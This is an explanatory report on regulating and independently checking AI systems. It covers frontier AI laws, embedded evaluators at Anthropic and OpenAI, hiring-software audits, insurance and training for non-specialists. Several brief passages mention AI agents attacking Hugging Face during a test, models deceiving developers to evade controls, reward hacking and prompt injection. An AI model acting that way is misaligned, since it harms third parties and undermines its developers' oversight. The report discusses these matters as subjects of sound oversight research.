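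The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but leaves the content to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the state the means to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) also argues that openness is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

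That is a reasonable way to begin, but California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less runs less risk of a fine. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and began during a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it. Singer and colleagues, one of whom has since joined Anthropic, want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

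New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of the Californian law. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and asks developers to describe their practices "in detail". It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to carry out the law. That office can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York may be able to require more precise frameworks without a new law.

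Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the review as a compliance audit. A company could therefore pass by keeping promises that were too weak.

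The EU regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems like the X-ray tool. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, and sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

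The code comes closer to the usual cycle than the state laws do. A developer that signs it must consider four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), look for others, model how they could cause harm, and compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk. But the developer writes those criteria and can base them on levels of capability, so the code only partly ensures that developers judge risk rather than capability. The possible fines are much larger than California's. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

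Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wants US federal law to require more than transparency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may advance and help build its own successors, but he opposes a general pause. The proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

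## Who checks the work, and how far can the check be relied on?

An organisation normally checks its own AI systems before any outsider does, and outsiders then rely heavily on the organisation's own records. A hospital buying the X-ray tool may see an audit report, a certificate and an insurance policy without knowing whether anyone has checked how the tool affects patients.

### The three lines and the outsiders

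The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, describes the checks inside an organisation as three lines. The people who run an activity own its risks and form the first line. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and internal auditors are the third. At the second hospital, the checks might look like this:

| Checker | Work on the X-ray tool | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
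| Radiology department (first line) | Uses the tool, counts its misses and switches it off if necessary | Hospital managers |
| Risk and compliance staff (second line) | Set the limit on misses and question the department's figures | Hospital managers |
| Internal audit (third line) | Checks whether the other two do their work | The hospital's board |
| Outside auditor | Examines the tool or the procedures around it and gives an opinion | The client, and the rules of the profession |
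| Certifier | Confirms that the provider meets a standard | The provider that pays it, and the body that accredits it |
| Regulator | Enforces the law | The government |

The same faulty number can mislead all of these checkers. Suppose the radiologist who confirms missed emergencies goes on leave and nobody replaces her. The monthly count falls from ten to three because fewer misses are being confirmed. This satisfies the risk staff, whose limit is 18, and any internal auditor who checks only that the department files its report on time. An auditor who also asks how the department arrived at the number will find the problem in minutes.

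Many AI developers may lack the third line, internal audit, since Stelling and colleagues gave most of the frameworks they scored a zero for it. At those companies, outsiders may be reviewing work that nobody independent within the company has checked.

### What an auditor looks at, and how hard

In a process audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation has sound procedures and follows them. In a system test, someone runs the system and measures what it does. Passing a process audit, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, doesn't show that the system works. A test can show that it works well today, but not whether anyone would notice if it got worse.

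Until recently, outsiders who examined frontier models often tested only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model in use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models.

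Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor collects enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the hospital's waiting-time records are accurate in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the records are wrong.

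If 10% of the recorded waiting times are wrong, an auditor who checks ten records at random has a 35% chance of finding no errors. With 30 records, the chance falls to 4%. A limited assurance engagement might not include checking individual records at all, so a reader should check how the conclusion is worded before relying on it.

These levels come from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. Auditors can apply it to AI, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales. However, ICAEW's head of technology policy considers it debatable whether the standard is sufficient. The standard sets out how auditors should gather evidence and report, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fair or safe system.

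### What makes a check credible

A checker must be competent enough to find the faults that matter, and independent enough of whoever pays it to report them. It needs access to the system and to records the client hasn't hand-picked. It also needs a criterion, because nobody can audit the claim that a tool is safe until someone has decided how many injuries are too many. It must be free to publish its findings, or at least to tell readers what it had to leave out.

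The lack of a criterion is a particular problem for frontier AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

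### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR is strongest on access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessors do.

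That access soon proved useful because METR's staff could read both the public and unpublished versions of an Anthropic report and tell the public how they differed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the unpublished version put the central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible. The difference matters because a doubling can mean that a model has crossed Anthropic's research threshold.

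In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

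The arrangement is much weaker on publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, and on 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The redactions matter more because METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra had hoped that outsiders could form their own judgement, but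 they can only read METR's.

METR's independence from Anthropic is disputed. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will.

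The objection about staffing is hard to dismiss, since the November report took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. The social ties are a reason for caution, but METR published a finding less reassuring than the company's public position. The most serious weakness is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares it to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Examiners can also order a bank to change. METR has no such power over Anthropic, though it can publish its findings, which examiners usually keep confidential.

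### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. They cover Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own subject.

Apollo Research has the clearest criteria. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. The team will assess four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding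 is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges the review's limits. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them even if the public doesn't.

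METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to the first line's job than to an independent check.

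In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points to another gap. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who could point out things the assessors have overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

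OpenAI also had a large say in what the assessors would look for. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company's own tests are poor.

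### New York City's compulsory audits

Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for these checks, whereas New York City has tried making audits compulsory for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under a law the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

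The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

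In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose recruiters approve every recommendation may conclude that it needs no audit, even if automation bias leads them to approve nearly all of them. Someone who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them, so the published results are probably better than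 those for all the software in use.

The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Those cases were unproven, but a gap that large suggests the agency's review was superficial.

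Waiting for complaints was a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant who never hears back cannot know that software rejected her. The fines are also low, starting at up to $500 and rising to at most $1,500 per violation, so some companies may have decided that publishing a bad result was riskier than being fined. The Illinois law on annual audits of frontier developers avoids some of this uncertainty because it applies to companies above a certain size, but regulators will still need to read the audits and act on them.

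### A market without settled standards

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which together employ an estimated 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects that the market will grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so the figures are a poor measure of how much outside checking takes place.

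The quality of the checks is uncertain. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Auditors also struggle to get the information they need from clients who worry about confidentiality or don't see the risk.

The UK government considered three remedies: certifying auditors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with the auditors. Certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on how to audit AI when they don't, and might discourage auditors from updating it. The process is also slow and expensive. Certifying cybersecurity products under one international scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. Accrediting firms depends on standards that are still few and narrow.

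The government plans a voluntary code of ethics first, then possibly a professional register that could begin with auditors. Starting with standards for people is sensible while methods are changing quickly, but a qualification mainly addresses competence, and a well-trained auditor can still depend on one large client for most of her income.

Accreditation has made most progress with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. In January 2026 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, gave BSI its first accreditation to certify organisations against the standard (Saxton, 2026, *A blueprint has to choose*). UKAS checks that BSI is competent and impartial, and BSI checks that a company manages its AI properly. This gives a buyer more assurance than a certificate from an unaccredited firm, but neither body has to test how well the AI performs its task, such as reading X-rays.

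### What insurers demand and exclude

An insurer has a stronger reason to check than an auditor, because the insurer pays when things go wrong. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. The X-ray tool's provider could guarantee that the tool flags at least 85% of emergencies and, once the insurer had examined its test results, buy cover for the cost of missing that target. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires repeated testing for weaknesses such as prompt injection.

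Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by adding standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording. Those clauses probably wouldn't affect the X-ray tool, because it scores images and doesn't create them. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for any use of AI, to go in policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. A hospital should read the exclusions in its policies before assuming it is covered.

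The main worry for insurers is many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by a single developer that leads to thousands of claims. Insurers also have little reason to care about harm above a policy's limit. If the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays the same for a $5 million accident as for a $5 billion one. Insurers' checks are therefore useful for ordinary products but poor for catastrophic risk.

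### Can a paid audit do more harm than good?

A certificate can make a dangerous product easier to sell. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, had approved the company's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before they came. The inspectors never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. When French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

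PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, but purchase records might have revealed the fraud. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to inspect records, test devices or arrive unannounced. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that something might be wrong, and announced visits made them less likely to find such evidence. EU law now requires unannounced audits of device makers at least once every five years, including tests of samples. Similarly, an auditor of the X-ray tool could test it on images the provider has never seen.

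Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can also help. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year trial with 473 factories. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

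This is the best evidence that the objection to paid audits is partly about how clients pay for them. The changes should transfer well to hiring software or hospital tools, where a regulator could assign auditors and have someone else recalculate a sample of the results. They transfer less well to frontier AI, because developers' claims about control often lack the legal limit and measuring instrument that exist for smoke. Random assignment also achieves little when only a few organisations can do the work and some of them share offices and friends with the people they assess.

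A central fund would still help, because an evaluator that doesn't depend on a developer for money or access is freer to displease it. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

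## How can professionals without a technical background be trained?

Many of the people who decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use have never built one. For the X-ray tool, they include the hospital's buyer, its radiologists, its internal auditor and the manager who signs the contract. None of them needs to know how to train a model, but each has a specific task that involves using evidence about the tool. Training should prepare them for those tasks, and researchers have only begun to test which kinds do.

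### What each role has to be able to do

| Role | Task | Example with the X-ray tool | When to call a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Question a supplier | Ask how many emergencies the test included and how many the tool missed in each group of patients | The answer depends on how the provider divided its data |
| Clinician | Spot a wrong output | Notice a collapsed lung on an unflagged image and report the miss | Similar misses keep happening and nobody knows why |
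| Auditor | Test a control | Compare the waiting times of 30 images from the busiest nights with the four-hour limit | The control is part of the model, or an attacker might try to get past it |
| Manager | Accept or refuse a risk | Sign a statement of how many patients may come to harm, who they are and when staff must switch the tool off | A small change in an uncertain number would reverse the decision |

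Suppose a supplier tells the second hospital that its tool is 99% accurate. Only 1% of that hospital's images show an emergency, so a tool that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate. The buyer can find this problem without knowing statistics, just by asking how many of the emergencies the tool found.

An auditor can test many controls without understanding the model. For example, to check that the software rejects images from portable machines, she can ask the network staff to send it a test image labelled as coming from one and watch the result.

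The manager mostly has to make a decision and put her name to it. If nobody decides, the tool keeps running and the hospital accepts the risk by default.

The clinician's task is probably the hardest to teach. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how AI feedback changed people's accuracy in interpreting X-rays. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, both for the whole group and for the students in it. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points in the whole group and by 9.6 points among the students. The students' larger loss is a reason to make sure that trainees can read X-rays without the tool before they start relying on it.

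### When to call a specialist

Some questions are easy to ask, but only an expert can judge the answer. A buyer might ask whether any patients appear in both the training data and the test data, because a model can do unusually well on patients whose data it was trained on. If the provider replies that it removed all duplicate examinations, a data specialist would probably notice at once that the same patient could still appear in both sets. A patient who had X-rays on two different days has two examinations, and the provider could have put one in each set.

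Before a buyer asks a supplier a question, it helps to write down which answer would change the decision. If she can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or can only take the supplier's word for it, she should bring in someone who can check.

The person needed to assess an AI system is often not an AI engineer. An emergency doctor can judge whether four hours is soon enough for a collapsed lung. A statistician can work out how much evidence 1,000 images provide if they come from only 400 patients. A hospital needs a security tester to find out whether a hidden instruction could hijack its letter-writing agent, and a lawyer to decide whether a miss rate that differs between patient groups is unlawful discrimination.

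### What Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has included a duty to train staff since February 2025. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate AI systems for them. AI literacy here means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

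In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced this with a weaker duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The duty still applies to every AI system, not only to high-risk ones, and it covers contractors as well as employees. An organisation has to consider what people already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on. A hospital that showed radiologists and billing clerks the same one-hour video would struggle to show that it had done this.

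The old wording of Article 4 at least allowed an inspector to ask whether staff knew enough. Under the new wording, a hospital can comply even if some of its staff learned nothing, as long as its measures were suitable. This is partly fair, since no employer can make someone learn. But Article 4 by itself now gives patients little protection from an untrained user.

The separate duty to have competent people oversee a high-risk system is stricter. Once it applies to the X-ray tool, a hospital that has offered a course could still break the law if the people overseeing the tool aren't competent to do so.

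The rewritten article also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy. It sets no deadline for either. Until they appear, a hospital can keep a record of who needed to learn what and how it checked that they had learned it, which would be worth doing even without the law.

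### The British skills framework and code of ethics

Britain has concentrated on people who check AI systems for a living. In a roadmap published in September 2025, the UK government promised a group of experts to turn AI assurance into a profession, and the group started work in June 2026. Its chair comes from BCS, the British professional body for IT. The members include the accreditation body UKAS, the standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society.

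In its first year, the group is supposed to produce a framework of skills and competences, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a list of the information that assessors need from the companies they assess. It will also make recommendations on data standards and how the profession should grow. The framework should describe good work in different assurance roles, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). ICAEW reported that the government also wants the framework to take account of existing certificates in fields such as cybersecurity and auditing, and to include routes into AI assurance for people who already work in other professions.

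Work on the framework and the code was still under way in September 2026, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, the trade association that leads the group's industry advisers. *One year on* also listed "no agreed competency framework" among the sector's problems. A British hospital therefore can't yet look up an AI auditor on a professional register and has to judge the auditor's experience for itself.

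The framework may also be of little use to the radiologist or the buyer, whose main job isn't assurance. For employees who use AI at work, Britain has the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework*, which dates from May 2024. A new draft is out for consultation. For accountants, CCAB, a committee of accountancy bodies, has posted a draft statement on the ethical use of AI and six draft case studies on its *AI Hub*. Case studies are promising because they are closer to how people encounter problems at work.

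### What the certificates test

Professionals can already earn certificates in AI audit and governance. Two of the best known are Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, and Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. DNV's *AAIA Preparation Course* describes the requirements for the AAIA. The table compares the two certificates with IIA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a course for auditors built around a case.

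| Qualification or course | Who can take it | What it covers | What participants have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AAIA | People with audit knowledge at the level of a certified IT or internal auditor, plus professional experience | AI governance, AI operations, and tools for auditing | Pass a supervised multiple-choice exam |
| IAPP's AIGP | Anyone | How AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use | Pass a supervised multiple-choice exam |
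| IIA's course | Internal and external auditors, ideally after a basic course | Governance, risk assessment and the stages of an AI audit | Audit a real-world case and write the documents |

The AAIA suits an experienced auditor who has to examine AI. The AIGP is more accessible to a lawyer, buyer or compliance manager because it doesn't require an audit background. A radiologist would get little from either, since neither teaches her to recognise when an AI system has misread an X-ray.

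A multiple-choice question can describe a realistic situation, but it lists the right answer among the options. An auditor examining an X-ray tool has to notice problems that nobody has listed. An employer can treat a certificate as evidence of knowledge and then set a short practical test. For example, a hospital could give each candidate half an hour with the tool's test report and ask what is missing.

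### Knowing about a risk and noticing it

Someone who can name the main risks of AI may still overlook them in a particular product. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a survey of 139 students, most of them studying computer science or data at one American university. The students first rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as loss of privacy. They then judged how risky ten AI applications were and how willing they would be to adopt them, without being told which risks each application was meant to illustrate.

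On a scale from 1 to 5, the named risks scored 3.70 on average and the applications 2.98. (The paper also gives 3.10 for the applications, but their ten scores average 2.98.) Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, while a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits scored only 3.14. The difference was statistically significant for nine of the ten pairs, all except bias in hiring. Students in computing and data were more concerned about the named risks than the 23 students from other fields and more willing to adopt the applications, but they didn't see significantly more risk in the applications.

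Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation", which goes further than their data allow. A person can reasonably worry about privacy in general and still consider one smart-home assistant fairly harmless. The survey had no right answers, so it can't show that the students missed anything. It also included few people from outside technology. Still, they sensibly advise teachers to give students cases and accounts of incidents in which nobody has labelled the risks, and to ask students to find the risks themselves.

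A US Navy programme provides some evidence on how to test people after such teaching. The six-week programme trained people to operate and maintain robots, and included six units on using AI. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier et al., 2025) followed two cohorts of 13 trainees. Their scores on short quizzes rose after the units, but neither cohort's scores on a general AI literacy test rose significantly.

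The general test was part of the problem. One question was about which of four research fields belongs to AI, which a robot operator has little need to know. Another was based on the assumption that AI can't understand irony. The researchers replaced 17 of the 30 questions with 13 new ones for the second cohort, but still found no significant improvement.

The second cohort ended with a competition that included practical AI tasks and a multiple-choice test based on naval scenarios. In one scenario, a trainee is checking a model that predicts landing gear failures against engineers' reports, and finds that many reports contain only vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to work out what this does to the model. (It may struggle to learn, because the labels are inconsistent.)

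The researchers then calculated how closely scores on each test correlated with performance on the practical tasks. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Practical task | Correlation with the revised literacy test | Correlation with the scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Explain in writing how they collected and labelled images | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Choose and label images to train a robot's recognition model | 0.43 | 0.61 |
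| Collect and organise a set of images | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The scenario test did better on two of the three tasks. (The paper's text says the written task was the one where the literacy test did better, which contradicts these figures.) But only ten people completed all the measures. With so few, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the gap between the two tests could easily be due to chance. Bogart and colleagues also proposed the scenario test as a measure of literacy only after seeing how well it worked. Nobody took it before the training, so it isn't known whether scores rise when people learn. Scenario tests are worth trying, but someone would have to repeat the result with many more people before an employer could rely on it.

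### Trained people and wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan examined how doctors trained to use AI respond when it gives them bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

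Reviewers scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors given correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the bad advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases it affected.

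This result shows that 20 hours of training, including practice at evaluating answers, was not enough to protect patients from bad advice. A hospital would be wrong to count such a course as a strong control. The training may still have helped, because all 44 doctors had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested changing what doctors see. In it, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a score supplied by three other language models. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

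The display therefore helped people who had already received training. It may help less in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which they might also make.

Training may also help doctors benefit from good advice from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models improve diagnosis more when doctors have had AI literacy training. Medical schools are starting to combine teaching with practice. One pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by an exercise with a chatbot.

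### Criticism that doesn't help

Being suspicious of AI isn't enough either, as KPMG's *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests. Researchers had AI agents complete tasks modelled on client work, then had 523 junior employees at the accounting and consulting firm do the work with the same AI. Of the employees, 50.1% did better than the AI alone, 25.8% did about as well, and 24.1% did worse.

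The employees who did worse had the same basic skills as those who did best, and they criticised the AI's work too. But their criticisms often concerned irrelevant points or sent the AI in the wrong direction. Those who matched the AI had mostly accepted what it gave them. The most successful employees set out the problem for the AI, used methods from their own field and revised the work several times.

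These descriptions deserve some caution because the researchers sorted people by their results and then looked for what each group had in common. KPMG also has an interest in the subject, since it advises clients on AI training. One of its executives calls the gap "coachable", but the researchers didn't coach anyone. This summer KPMG launched a training programme for employees at all levels, according to McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*. If some offices start later than others, the firm could compare them to see whether the training closes the gap.

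Safety training should teach people which faults matter. A buyer can criticize the X-ray tool without making any patient safer, for example by sending its provider 40 objections about the layout of the manual.

### How quickly beginners can learn hazard analysis

Beginners can start using a method such as FMEA or STPA after a short introduction. In the experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 21 students had two hours of training in each method, half an hour on the theory and the rest on exercises. They then had two hours to apply it. Only five had any background in safety analysis.

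STPA produced the most safety requirements and also covered the most types. On average, it covered 70% of the types identified across all three methods, compared with 60% for FMEA and 30% for fault trees. The students considered all three methods about equally easy to use. STPA was the slowest, taking nearly the full two hours on average, so some groups may have run out of time.

The participants were engineering and computing students who had worked with software in machines, so a nurse or a lawyer might need longer. The experiment also had no untrained group for comparison, and anyone might have thought of some of the requirements without training, such as keeping a train's doors shut while it moves.

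Research on fault trees suggests that notation matters too. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier experiment in which seven doctoral researchers, and later eleven industry experts, tried both ordinary fault trees and ones divided by component. The divided version seemed promising for people with little experience. In another set of experiments, students and researchers took longer with a notation that also showed the system's changing states than with the alternatives. A course for non-specialists can therefore reasonably start with a plain table and leave more elaborate diagrams for later.

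### An illustrative course on the X-ray tool

The following one-day course is an untried illustration, and its figures are invented. It is for teams of four, each with a buyer, a clinician, an auditor and a manager. Every team receives a ten-page file about the X-ray tool at an invented hospital. The file contains several unlabelled problems.

| Part | Minutes | What the team produces |
|---|---|---|
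| State the purpose and who is affected | 45 | One sentence on what the tool is for, and a list of everyone it could hurt |
| Find hazards | 90 | A table of possible failures and a list of unsafe decisions |
| Estimate one risk | 60 | A number of serious injuries a year, with a range |
| Find the gap in a safety case | 60 | The missing step and the evidence that would fill it |
| Decide | 45 | A signed page accepting or refusing the risk |

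**Purpose.** According to the file, the tool is for adults, but the children's ward uses the same queue at weekends. A team that writes "the tool helps radiologists work faster" has left out the patients and will probably miss the children too. The teacher asks each team to read its list aloud and say which people on it would never know that the tool had affected them.

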